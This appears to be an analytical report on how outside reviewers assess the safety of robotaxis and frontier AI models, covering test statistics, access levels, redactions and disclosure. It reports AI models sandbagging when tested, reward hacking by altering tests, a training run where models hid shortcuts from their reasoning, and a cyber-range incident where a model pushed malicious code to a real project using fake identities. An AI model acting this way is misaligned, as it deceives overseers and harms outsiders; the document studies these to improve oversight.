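A hypothetical AI agent does office work and has access to customers' files. The assessor worries that it might delete or leak data nobody told it to touch, but sees no such failure in 10,000 test tasks. By the formula, the failure rate could still be 0.03 per cent. At that rate, if customers ran the agent a million times a day, it would fail 300 times a day.

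To bring the bound down to one failure in a million runs, or one a day, the assessor needs about three million runs without a failure. A large developer could afford that many, but an outside assessor might not be able to. Customers would complete the same number in the first three days after release.

Checking the results may be harder than producing them. If a person takes five minutes to read the record of each run, three million records take 250,000 hours, or about 140 working years. In practice the assessor would probably use another AI model as the grader, and the grader will miss some failures. If it catches a fraction $d$ of them, a clean record only limits the true failure rate to about

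$$\frac{3}{n \times d}$$

So a grader that catches half the failures doubles the bound. If the grader never detects a particular kind of failure, $d$ is zero for that kind and more runs won't lower the bound on it.

### When the test differs from real use

The formula also assumes that the trials resemble real use. Suppose that a fraction $s$ of real use consists of situations that the test left out. In the worst case the system always fails in them, so the bound on its overall failure rate is roughly

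$$\frac{3}{n} + s$$

If one task in a thousand is of a kind that nobody tested, the upper bound on the failure rate stays above 0.1 per cent even after a billion test runs without a failure. To claim a failure rate of one in a million, a tester would have to show that untested kinds of task make up less than a millionth of real use.

For an autonomous system this is very hard to show. London and Danks (2018) point out in *Regulating Autonomous Vehicles* that ordinary performance standards assume a well-defined context of operation. Engineers can usually specify the conditions an engine part must withstand, and a driver who switches on cruise control decides whether the road suits it. But a self-driving car has to recognise the context itself and choose how to behave, and companies build such cars for situations that nobody can fully specify in advance.

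London and Danks list seven sources of uncertainty. For example, the set of contexts may be open-ended, and the features that distinguish one context from another may change with the city or with how pedestrians behave. The car's sensors may not detect those features in all conditions. How quickly and safely the car can recover from mistaking the context is also uncertain.

London and Danks give the example of a delivery truck that travels between a few fixed depots. If the company sends the same truck, with the same software, to any address in a city, its safety must be evaluated again because it will meet many more contexts. Even on the fixed routes, a road closure can force it onto streets that its developers did not plan for. London and Danks therefore consider a claim such as two million accident-free miles "relatively uninformative" unless the company also says where and in what conditions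 it drove them.

A tester doesn't need a list of contexts if the car drives on the streets where it will work, because unusual situations will then turn up as often as they do in real use. The formula is valid for that kind of test, but the tester has to drive the full 275 million miles, and the result may not hold for another city or season.

The alternative is to test chosen scenarios, which takes far fewer miles but requires a list of scenarios. Suppose again that a robotaxi meets a closed freeway lane once in 10,000 miles. Showing that it crashes in no more than one in 10,000 closures takes about 30,000 encounters without a crash, or 300 million miles on the road. A simulator could produce those encounters much faster, but the simulation must be realistic, and someone must have thought to include closed lanes.

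Real use also changes after the test. *Assured Autonomy*, a workshop report by Topcu, Bliss and colleagues (2020), notes that the surroundings of autonomous systems evolve, sometimes abruptly, and may include adversaries. People will look for instructions that make an AI agent misbehave, and a sample of past ordinary tasks won't contain the attacks they find later. Some AI models can also recognise when they are being tested, so they may behave differently in use.

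### When the trials are not independent

Ten thousand test runs may amount to far fewer independent trials. Suppose the assessor wrote 100 tasks and generated 100 slight variations of each. The agent will probably handle all the variations of a task in much the same way. If it handles them identically, the assessor has in effect run only 100 trials, and the upper bound on the failure rate is 3 per cent instead of 0.03 per cent.

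Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, study this problem with a model that has two numbers. One is the failure rate $x$. The other, $\lambda$, is the probability that a failure on one trial is followed by a failure on the next. The chance of $n$ clean trials is then

$$(1-x)\left(1-\frac{(1-\lambda)\,x}{1-x}\right)^{n-1}$$

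If the trials are independent, $\lambda$ equals $x$ and the expression reduces to $(1-x)^n$. An agent that fails in 0.03 per cent of runs then has a 5 per cent chance of getting through 10,000 runs without a failure. If its failures come in clusters of 100 on average, so that $\lambda$ is 0.99, the chance is 97 per cent. Failures could cluster like this if the agent fails only when a customer's files are in some unusual state that lasts for many runs. The test would then provide almost no evidence about whether the agent meets the 0.03 per cent limit.

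Salako and Zhao also find that more clean tests can eventually reduce an assessor's confidence. They consider assessors who think there is a 5 per cent chance that success on one test makes success on the next more likely. As clean results accumulate, the lowest confidence consistent with these assessors' beliefs rises, peaks and then falls towards zero. This is because an extremely long clean record increasingly suggests that the tests are too easy or the oracle is missing failures, rather than that the system is reliable.

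A related paper, *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), applies the idea to self-driving cars. Confidence can grow towards certainty after a record with some failures, even when such doubts would limit it after a record with none. One explanation is that a few failures show that the test can detect them.

These results describe the worst case that an assessor's beliefs allow, so they are not a reason to distrust every clean record. An assessor can reduce the doubt by planting known faults and checking whether the tests catch them, but this requires more access than running the finished product does.

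### When the system changes

The trials must also all test the same system. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) states that testing supports a reliability claim only if the testers used the same version of the software. In a 2025 mailing-list message, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Strigini defends RAND's conclusion and notes that its calculation assumes that neither the car nor the way people use it changes.

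Developers change their systems often. If Waymo's fleet of about 4,000 cars drove 150 miles a day each and received new software every month, each version would cover 18 million miles. Even if nobody died in those miles, the version's true death rate could still be about fifteen times the human rate.

Most updates change only part of the software, so evidence from earlier versions is still useful. But a repair can introduce a new fault, and Littlewood and Strigini warn that there is no limit to how much worse a bad fix can make a program. Zhao and colleagues calculate how much of the old evidence carries over. In their example, an old version has driven 69 million miles without a death, enough to support the claim that it is as safe as human drivers. If the assessor is 99 per cent sure that the new version is no worse, the new version needs to drive another 19 million miles without a death,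 compared with about 170 million if the assessor is only 80 per cent sure.

The last figure is larger than the 69 million miles that the old version needed because the assessor had strong independent grounds for confidence in the old version, but doubts the comparison that the case for the new one depends on. A developer that can show exactly what it changed, and what the change affects, may therefore save more than 100 million miles of testing.

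### How evidence about the design shortens the test

The old version's 69 million miles are a quarter of RAND's 275 million. The difference comes from what the assessor believed before the test. The smaller figure comes from a method now known as conservative Bayesian inference, which Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues helped to develop in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (2011).

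An ordinary Bayesian analysis requires the assessor to assign a probability to every possible failure rate, which few people could honestly do. The conservative version requires much less, and the assessor might say only, "I am 90 per cent confident that the car meets its engineering goal." Many sets of beliefs are consistent with that statement, and the method uses the one that gives the lowest confidence after the test.

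For a clean record, the worst case is simple. With probability $\theta$ the failure rate is exactly at the goal, $\varepsilon$. Otherwise it is just above the highest acceptable rate, $p$. After $n$ clean miles, the assessor's confidence $c$ that the rate is acceptable is given by

$$\frac{c}{1-c} = \frac{\theta}{1-\theta} \times e^{\,n(p-\varepsilon)}$$

Zhao and colleagues take the human death rate as the acceptable limit and a rate a hundred times lower as the goal. An assessor who is already 90 per cent confident that a system meets the goal starts with odds of 9 to 1. Reaching 95 per cent confidence, or odds of 19 to 1, requires only roughly doubling those odds, which takes 69 million miles of testing. An assessor who is 10 per cent confident starts with odds of 1 to 9 and needs 476 million miles, more than RAND's figure.

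The method is less favourable to the company when testing includes deaths. Zhao and colleagues consider a case with 43 deaths, in which the company wants to show that its cars are 20 per cent safer than human drivers. RAND's approach requires about 5 billion miles of driving, while the conservative method requires 79 billion, even for an assessor who started out 90 per cent confident. Even a clean driving record can never justify a claim that the cars are safer than the engineering goal, because the assessor had no grounds for believing they were.

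The source of the 90 per cent therefore matters a great deal. Zhao and colleagues suggest that it could rest partly on a separate safety system that monitors the car and stops it. Such a system can be simple enough for engineers to verify by conventional methods. Simulation results and experience with similar systems could add to the confidence. Most of this evidence consists of design documents, verification results and development records that the developer holds.

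The same test can lead two careful people to very different conclusions. After 69 million clean miles, an engineer who started with 90 per cent confidence reaches 95 per cent. An outside assessor who started at 10 per cent, having seen none of the design evidence, reaches only 19 per cent. For the assessor to agree with the engineer without hundreds of millions more miles, the developer has to share the evidence behind the engineer's initial confidence, and the assessor has to be able to judge it.

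The engineer's 90 per cent may not be justified either. Littlewood and Strigini consider a company that argues from its record. If a development method has succeeded $n$ times out of $n$, and the company had no other reason to trust it, the expected chance of success next time is

$$\frac{n+1}{n+2}$$

Reaching 90 per cent takes eight successes, each an earlier system that really met its goal. If the goal is to be a hundred times safer than human drivers, confirming one success from mileage alone would take about 27.5 billion miles without a death, a record no robotaxi company can have.

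Mathematical proofs do not remove the problem, because they apply to a formal description of the system and its surroundings, which may not match reality. Littlewood and Strigini also find that combining a good development record with a long failure-free test increases confidence only modestly.

Insiders' advantage over outsiders comes from what they know about the design and its history. The same number of clean trials gives them no more certainty than it gives an outsider. Neither can run enough trials before a release to test adequately for the rarest and most serious failures, so testing alone cannot justify a near-certain approval.

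## What do outside reviewers not get to see?

An outside reviewer who cannot run enough tests can compensate with evidence about how the developer built the system, if the developer shares it. For frontier AI models, a contract mostly determines what the reviewer sees before release. Brundage and colleagues report that developers typically write these contracts case by case and that the public rarely sees the terms. Developers can also substantially influence when an assessment happens, what it covers and what the assessors may publish.

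### Six levels of access

The usual categories of access come from *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024), which argues that reviewers need to do more than run a model. Black-box access lets a reviewer send inputs and read outputs. White-box access also lets them inspect the model's inner workings and retrain it. Outside-the-box access covers information about how the developer built and deployed the model. These categories can be divided further into six access levels, which let a reviewer answer different safety questions.

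A reviewer who can only query a model can establish that it has a dangerous ability, for example by getting it to write working attack code. Establishing that the model lacks the ability is much harder, because it may fail at a task it can do. The developer's safeguards may have blocked it, the reviewer may have asked in the wrong way, or the model may have recognised the test and underperformed on purpose.

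Access to the model's reasoning helps a reviewer tell these explanations apart. Many models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and developers often keep the full text from customers. Before OpenAI released GPT-5, METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, had an AI system review the model's reasoning. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), the review helped METR judge that GPT-5 was unlikely to be strategically underperforming, and it also caught many cases of cheating. A reviewer with access to the model's internals can also examine the numbers it computes while producing an answer, for example to look for a pattern that appears whenever the model recognises a test.

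A reviewer who is allowed to modify the model can retrain it to stop refusing dangerous requests. This shows what a thief could get out of a stolen model, or anyone could get out of one that has been openly released. Retraining also helps reviewers find hidden abilities. If a little retraining makes a model good at a task it had always failed, the model could probably already do most of it.

With access to training records, a reviewer can judge whether test results mean what they seem to mean by checking whether the test questions were in the training data and which behaviour the developer rewarded or penalised. For GPT-5, OpenAI answered an "assurance checklist" from METR, and the answers made METR more confident that its measurements were not misleading. Such answers are weaker evidence than the records because the reviewer has to trust the developer who gives them.

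Developers use their models internally before releasing them, and sometimes never release them. A review held only at public release comes too late for the risks of this internal use. A reviewer who sees the internal use can ask what the models have permission to do, what has gone wrong, and how much the models help build their successors. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

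Finally, a reviewer can learn from staff interviews which records exist, how to interpret them and where the staff disagree. One Anthropic researcher told METR that colleagues once left some experiments untried because coding each one would have taken a day or two, but now test many more ideas with AI's help. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that another researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest reason for the company's faster progress. A reviewer would not have found the hiring explanation in any benchmark. Staff can also be wrong about their own work. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster, which METR treated as very loose evidence.

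A reviewer may have some of the later levels of access without the earlier ones. For example, they may get interviews and training data but be unable to try the model.

Much the same levels of access exist for robotaxis. An assessor of Waymo's closed-lane remedy could watch the car on a test track, read logs of what its software perceived and planned, insert a fault, study the training data and old bug reports, review incidents from the service, and question the engineers. The track test would show whether the car stops at the closures the assessor set up. The bug reports might reveal a type of closure that the engineers know the software misses but that the assessor might never have thought to test.

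### The AI Assurance Levels

Access levels describe what a reviewer may see and do, while the AI Assurance Levels, which Brundage and colleagues proposed in January 2026, describe how much confidence others can place in the result of the review. At the lower levels, auditors rely more on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At the higher levels, they make fewer assumptions and examine all the relevant systems, company processes and risks.

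Brundage and colleagues recommend level one as a baseline for frontier AI in general. They want the most advanced companies to reach level two soon. At that level, auditors would get more non-public information, depend less on the company's statements and look at risks across the whole company. They think auditors should have information in proportion to the scope of the audit, including model internals, training processes, staff interviews, governance records and how the company allocates its computing power.

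Most outside assessments at the time used only public information and publicly available products, so they fell short of level one, the best of current practice. METR's work at Anthropic later that year probably falls between levels one and two. METR saw a lot of internal data and studied the company's research as a whole, but Anthropic could refuse individual requests. METR therefore could not have ruled out a serious deception, whereas an auditor at level four could.

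### Google's penalty for shortcuts

An experiment Google described in October 2026 shows why a reviewer may need the training records even when the finished model and its reasoning are available. During training, models sometimes find shortcuts that earn a high score without doing the task properly, which researchers call reward hacking. For instance, a model that should repair a program might alter the tests so that the broken program passes. Developers want to penalise this. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well.

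Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), states that terms related to hacking became 61 per cent less frequent in the model's reasoning over the course of training, while features of its solutions that are associated with shortcuts became 26 per cent more common. A reviewer who saw only the reasoning could easily have concluded that the model was taking far fewer shortcuts. The share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. If the number of shortcuts grew by 26 per cent, the model took about four times as many unmentioned ones at the end of training as at the start.

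In a comparable run where the penalty could not affect the reasoning, the model mentioned its shortcuts at a roughly constant rate. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the change. The run was small and did not contribute to any production model, so it doesn't show that any Google product conceals its shortcuts.

An outside reviewer who received only the final model from this run might check the solutions and find shortcuts that the reasoning doesn't mention. But the reviewer would have no earlier version to compare it with, and would not know that training had made the reasoning a less reliable guide. METR based its inference about GPT-5's underperformance partly on the model's reasoning, so a similar penalty in GPT-5's training would have weakened that inference considerably. To check for such a penalty, a reviewer needs access to the training records or an honest answer from the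 developer.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. The speedup matters because a company whose models improve much faster has less time to find and fix the dangers of each one.

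METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for data analysis. The team held about fifteen interviews and received measurements from several stages of training, figures for the computing power used at each stage, benchmark scores for unreleased models, Anthropic's own analyses of the speed-up, and its forecasts for a future model. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR as calling this access "unprecedented". In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) described METR's access as employee-like. Some see this kind of access as a remedy for the weakness of outside assessment.

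METR's access still differed from an employee's. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that METR did not have unrestricted use of Anthropic's internal systems. METR did not request or receive access to try the unreleased models itself. Midway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable, before METR had reached any conclusion. Brundage and colleagues think auditors should see this allocation, among other items.

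Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them. The main published evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks. The score had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it had before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

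That interval allows only for uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable assumptions, such as about how benchmark tasks vary in difficulty, give figures between 1.1 and 2.9, and most of them fit the data about equally well. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. An unusually slow period before late 2025 could also make the later progress look faster than it was.

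METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration by October 2026, but said this was substantially uncertain. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It reported that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human involvement, although researchers saw "signs of life".

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The redacted material included key intermediate measurements, estimates of progress in algorithms, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic's stated aim was to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from the report, and METR had the right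 to disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the missing material. METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

METR's own interests also affect how far to trust that judgement. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without this conflict reviewed that person's work. METR also acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. This gives it some reason to soften its criticism, though its blunt account of the redactions suggests it did not soften it much here.

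### Two versions of the August risk report

The redactions removed evidence from METR's report. METR also compared what Anthropic had told the public with what it had written privately.

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains the threshold for dramatic acceleration in Anthropic's safety policy. Anthropic meets it when the company observes or expects progress in its models' capabilities that is twice as fast as in the fastest sustained period before AI contributed much to the research. The cause must also plausibly be AI, rather than more computing power or other inputs.

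In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic stated that AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) also reported this. METR read a private version of the report. According to Brinsa, the central estimate there was just below two, and Anthropic thought it more likely to be too high than too low. But Anthropic also wrote there that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". From figures in the private version, METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a speedup factor of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

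A reader of the public version could not tell that Anthropic thought it might already have crossed the threshold of 2 in its policy. The public statement matched the company's central estimate, so it wasn't false, and the difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in either figure.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. On 10 November, five days after METR published, Anthropic announced in an amended share-offering document that it had met the threshold. Anthropic based this on what it expected from future models rather than on what it had observed.

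A reviewer can also agree with a company's conclusion after rejecting its argument. METR (2026) reviewed the same part of Anthropic's February risk report, which rated the risk as very low. METR found the evidence inadequate, partly because the report relied on a small staff survey and counted a missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the rating on that evidence alone, but it agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model. Someone who learned only that METR agreed would think the report's evidence was much stronger than METR found it to be.

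The February report also relied substantially on non-public evidence. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR says it had seen some of this evidence through other work with Anthropic but did not review whether the company was right to leave it out.

### What METR could know and what the public can check

| Question | What METR had | What the public can check |
|---|---|---|
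| How fast are Anthropic's models improving? | Benchmark scores for released and unreleased models | The analysis and the scores of released models; nobody outside can rerun the tests on unreleased ones |
| Did more training compute cause the acceleration? | Compute figures for each stage of training | Only METR's statement that faster compute growth was not the cause |
| How much of the acceleration is due to AI? | Internal measurements, company analyses and interviews | METR's estimate of about 80 per cent and a few of its reasons |
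| Will bottlenecks slow it down? | Details of bottlenecks and company forecasts | Only METR's conclusion that it found no obvious ones for the next year |
| How good are the unreleased models in use? | Scores and employees' accounts, but not the models | Very little |
| How does Anthropic divide compute between safety and capabilities? | No completed check | Nothing |

Mowshowitz notes that including the unreleased models raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to about 1.9. He thinks that with only the public models, someone could still argue that progress had jumped once, with the Mythos model, and otherwise continued at its old rate. An assessor without internal access could therefore have analyzed all the available data carefully and reached a different conclusion.

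METR's access improved its own knowledge far more than the public's. Readers can now be fairly sure that competent outsiders saw the internal data and found about a twofold acceleration, but they can't tell whether METR weighed the redacted evidence well. Even METR staff outside the project were in this position. Cotra, who works at METR, did not see the unredacted report and concluded from the public version that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold.

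News reports simplified the finding further. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI about twice as quickly as a year earlier. METR's estimate was for well-specified tasks and compared progress with a longer period, from March 2024 to October 2025.

The number of redactions is a poor guide to how much a reviewer knew, because a developer has little to remove from a review by someone who never saw sensitive information. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review, but did neither. The review was published in full, but it was based on much less evidence than METR's heavily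 redacted November report.

In the essay *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argued that nobody can develop safety standards by relying on judgements that others cannot inspect. She wrote that companies don't yet make standardised claims about risk that an auditor could cleanly confirm or refute, and that researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI might try to escape human control. A financial auditor, by contrast, can keep a company's books confidential because the rules for reading them are already public and largely settled. If Cotra is right, giving a few trusted reviewers more access will not be enough, because other researchers need to see the evidence to find the mistakes and agree on better methods.

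### What a developer's silence tells a reviewer

Economists have an argument that withheld evidence should not be much of a problem. Grossman (1981) and Milgrom (1981) studied sellers who can either prove how good their product is or stay silent. Suppose a developer runs a safety test scored from 0 to 100, and every score is equally likely beforehand. The developer can publish the true score at no cost or publish nothing, but cannot fake it.

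If reviewers treated silence as an average score of 50, every developer scoring above 50 would publish, and those who stayed silent would average 25. Sensible reviewers would then treat silence as a score of 25, so every developer scoring above 25 would publish too. This continues until only a developer scoring zero has no reason to publish. Reviewers should therefore treat a missing score as the worst score, and developers, knowing this, will disclose almost everything.

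The argument requires reviewers to know that the score exists. Dye (1985) studied what happens when they don't. Let $q$ be the probability that the developer ran the test, and measure scores from 0 to 1. Some silent developers now have nothing to publish, so reviewers treat silence as a middling score, $t$. A developer that did run the test and scored below $t$ is better off saying nothing. Since $t$ has to equal the average score of all the silent developers, counting those without a test as average,

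$$t = \frac{(1-q)\times\frac{1}{2} + qt\times\frac{t}{2}}{(1-q) + qt}, \quad\text{so}\quad t = \frac{\sqrt{1-q}}{1+\sqrt{1-q}}$$

If reviewers think the developer is as likely to have run the test as not, $t$ is 0.41, and the developer can hide any result in the worst 41 per cent. If they are 90 per cent sure that the developer ran the test, it can still hide the worst 24 per cent, and if they are 99 per cent sure, the worst 9 per cent.

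Reviewers of AI models often don't know what tests a developer has run, which earlier versions of the model it kept or what its staff have noticed. Anthropic's public August report left out the sentence about exceeding a factor of two, and people who read only that report couldn't hold this against the company because they had no reason to think the sentence existed. Mowshowitz, who reviewed the public report in *Anthropic Risk Report*, thought somewhat better of the company afterwards, but only on the presumption that it was "not silently omitting the worst of it". Regulators outside AI face the same danger. California's DMV, for example, found that Cruise, a robotaxi company, had given it an incomplete account of a crash.

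A developer may also leave something out because it doesn't know about it. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists, the same August report disclosed that a gap in one of Anthropic's classifiers, the automatic filters that screen for dangerous uses, had lasted eleven months before the company noticed it. The disclosure counts in the company's favour, but it also shows why a reviewer can't assume the worst about everything a developer leaves out.

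If reviewers excuse developers for not reporting evidence they don't have, a developer that expects a bad result may prefer not to run the test. Google could report the effect of its training penalty only because someone later analysed the run.

A reviewer who knows what evidence exists can infer more from what a developer leaves out. Interviews help, because an engineer may mention a test that no report describes. A checklist like the one METR gave OpenAI also helps, because the developer has to answer each specific question, refuse or lie. Disclosing redactions helps the public in a similar way. Readers of METR's November report know that estimates of algorithmic progress exist and that Anthropic removed them.

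Even then, they can't conclude that the estimates are bad, because publishing them would also harm the developer. In the example with scores from 0 to 100, suppose everyone knows the developer ran the test, but publishing the result would give away trade secrets worth 20 points to it. Developers with scores up to 40 will then stay silent. A developer with a score of exactly 40 is left with 20 points if it publishes, and reviewers who treat silence as the average of 0 to 40 also give it 20.

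It is unclear which results Anthropic would consider bad, because evidence of very fast progress could worry regulators and help competitors but also impress investors. Mowshowitz suspects that the redacted evidence makes a stronger case for acceleration than the published benchmarks do. If so, the redactions made METR's conclusion look less well supported than it was.

### Why developers keep evidence secret

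Developers have some good reasons for secrecy. Anthropic writes that some information relevant to its safety work could help malicious actors, and that some, such as information about compute and training, is commercially sensitive. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the redacted details could show other laboratories how to go faster. Anyone who thinks AI is already developing too quickly has a reason to take that argument seriously, though withholding the details also protects Anthropic's lead.

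Sharing secrets with an outside reviewer creates another place from which they can be stolen. A small nonprofit holding the training secrets of several developers would be an attractive target. METR (2026) disclosed two attacks on its systems that year. In March, attackers stole a key for using public AI models and ran up a large bill. In May, attackers probed METR's public infrastructure and tried to reach internal data through an access point that METR had mistakenly left exposed. They failed, and METR believes that neither attack reached sensitive information, but it called both incidents near-misses and increased its spending on security.

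These reasons justify withholding evidence from the public much better than they justify withholding it from a reviewer. Brundage and colleagues accept that many details should remain confidential, but point out that companies routinely show sensitive information to financial auditors, potential buyers and security testers under controlled terms. METR's months at Anthropic show that a frontier developer can do this too. The risk of a leak may justify making reviewers read certain files at the developer's offices, but it hardly justifies withholding the files entirely.

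A company can also give the same reasons for redacting evidence that is merely embarrassing. Only METR and Anthropic can compare the redacted passages with the stated purpose. In METR's pilot with four developers earlier in 2026, the companies redacted nothing important to the report's conclusions beyond what the report noted. The subject of an assessment probably has a large effect on how much a company redacts. A study of how quickly a company's research is advancing, for example, depends on the information its competitors most want.

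### The dispute over British access

A developer willing to share a model may still withhold it because its government objects. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to Britain's AISI until the US government had tested them, according to a Politico account cited in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg.

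Anthropic kept its Mythos 5.1 model from AISI. It announced that only a set of American organisations could use the model, and that it was working with the US government to give more partners access as quickly as possible. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that the institute did not have the model.

A senior American official told Politico that the government wanted to make sure its own systems were secure before companies shared the models with partners. This makes some sense for a model that is very good at hacking, since each additional tester adds to the risk of a leak, and the government could use the time to repair its software. But AISI is a public body in an allied country with long experience of testing unreleased models, and the request postponed one of the few checks by people with no stake in the developer's success. The official also gave a simpler reason, unrelated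 to leaks, "because they're American companies".

The White House then reversed its decision. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that American developers could again give AISI early access, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Neither the administration nor the companies immediately commented. AISI had lost its early access without any finding against its work or security, and it had no formal say in that decision or the one that restored access. Britain could not have compelled the companies to hand over the models in the meantime.

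## Do outside reviewers have the expertise?

A reviewer with full access to a system still has to understand what they find. That takes general technical skill, such as knowing how neural networks tend to fail. It also takes knowledge of the particular system's quirks and history, and a settled method for deciding whether the evidence is good enough. Outside bodies can hire people with general skill if they pay enough. Knowledge of a system builds up mainly inside its developer, over months of work. Nobody has a settled method for judging frontier AI models, not even the companies that make them.

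A crash in March 2023 illustrates the difference between general engineering skill and knowledge of a particular system. One of Cruise's robotaxis ran into the back of an articulated bus. Missy Cummings, an engineer who had advised NHTSA, describes the crash in IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*. It surprised experts, many of whom had thought such a crash nearly impossible for a car with cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with lasers). Cruise said its software had used the dimensions of a normal bus to estimate where the back of this one would be, and had rejected lidar data that showed the correct position. An engineer who knew how the software estimated a bus's length could have predicted trouble with longer buses, but an equally good outside engineer would have had to think of testing one.

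### Hiring general skill

Cummings joined NHTSA in late 2021 as its senior safety adviser, after 20 years of designing and testing unmanned systems. In 2023 she concluded that too few people in federal and state transport departments, or in the defence and homeland security departments, understood the technology deeply enough to argue for balanced rules. As a result, she said, industry greatly influenced discussions of regulation despite its clear conflict of interest. This is one person's judgement, given without staffing figures, and she had been calling for stricter regulation since at least 2016.

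Cummings thought the shortage would be easy to fix. She suggested raising pay and offering bonuses, placing officials in university laboratories, rewarding professors who serve in government, and giving scholarships to students who agree to work there for a few years. Buhl and colleagues are less optimistic about pay, since a regulator may have to offer unusually high salaries to attract people from private companies. Scholarships would also take years to produce anyone who could review a safety case.

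Britain's AISI recruited much faster than that. AISI reports that it took on 23 researchers and hired leaders from DeepMind and Oxford between October 2023 and February 2024. By May, it says, its technical team had more than 30 researchers. By July 2026 it was stress-testing the systems that AI companies use internally to monitor their own models. A government can evidently hire people with general skills quickly when it creates a new body for the purpose. An established agency with fixed pay scales would probably find this harder.

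A review team has to cover every field that bears on safety, so a few excellent recruits are not enough. Koopman's example of a board with a shallow grasp of machine learning also applies to an outside team. Reviewing Waymo's closed-lane remedy takes people who understand perception software, simulation, statistics, roadworks and how police direct traffic. If serious faults are equally likely in each of these five fields and the team covers only four, it will miss about a fifth of the faults, however good its four specialists are.

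The form of regulation also affects how much a regulator learns. An agency that writes detailed technical rules has to learn what good practice is. If it asks for a safety case instead, the developer chooses how to show that the system is safe. Buhl and colleagues warn that the regulator may then rely more on industry for knowledge of safety practices and develop less expertise of its own. California and the UN forum have moved towards safety cases.

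Buhl and colleagues still favour safety cases for frontier AI, partly because developers have more of the relevant knowledge. They expect reviewers to improve with practice, and suggest that a new review body could start by advising and later get the power to decide. This seems sensible, but the body could not block a release until it had that power.

In 2024 they also raised a possible conflict between independence and expertise, which they did not measure. Inside a company, a more independent reviewer such as an ethics board may have less time and less hands-on experience with models than the safety team. The conflict need not apply to outsiders who test models full time, as AISI's researchers do.

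### AISI's test of July 2026

An AISI test shows both what skilled outsiders can find and how they can go wrong. AISI was comparing two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for testing how well a model can hack. According to its *Incident Report*, it ran seven models 122 times in all. To measure the models' maximum ability, it gave them internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking.

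In ten of the runs, a model went beyond its task and acted against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and used fake identities to press the maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

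Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs, or 21 per cent, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of 35. The other five models took no unsanctioned actions, but they had only 44 runs between them, or about nine each. Nine runs without an unsanctioned action are consistent with a rate as high as 28 per cent, so the test is weak evidence that those five would behave better.

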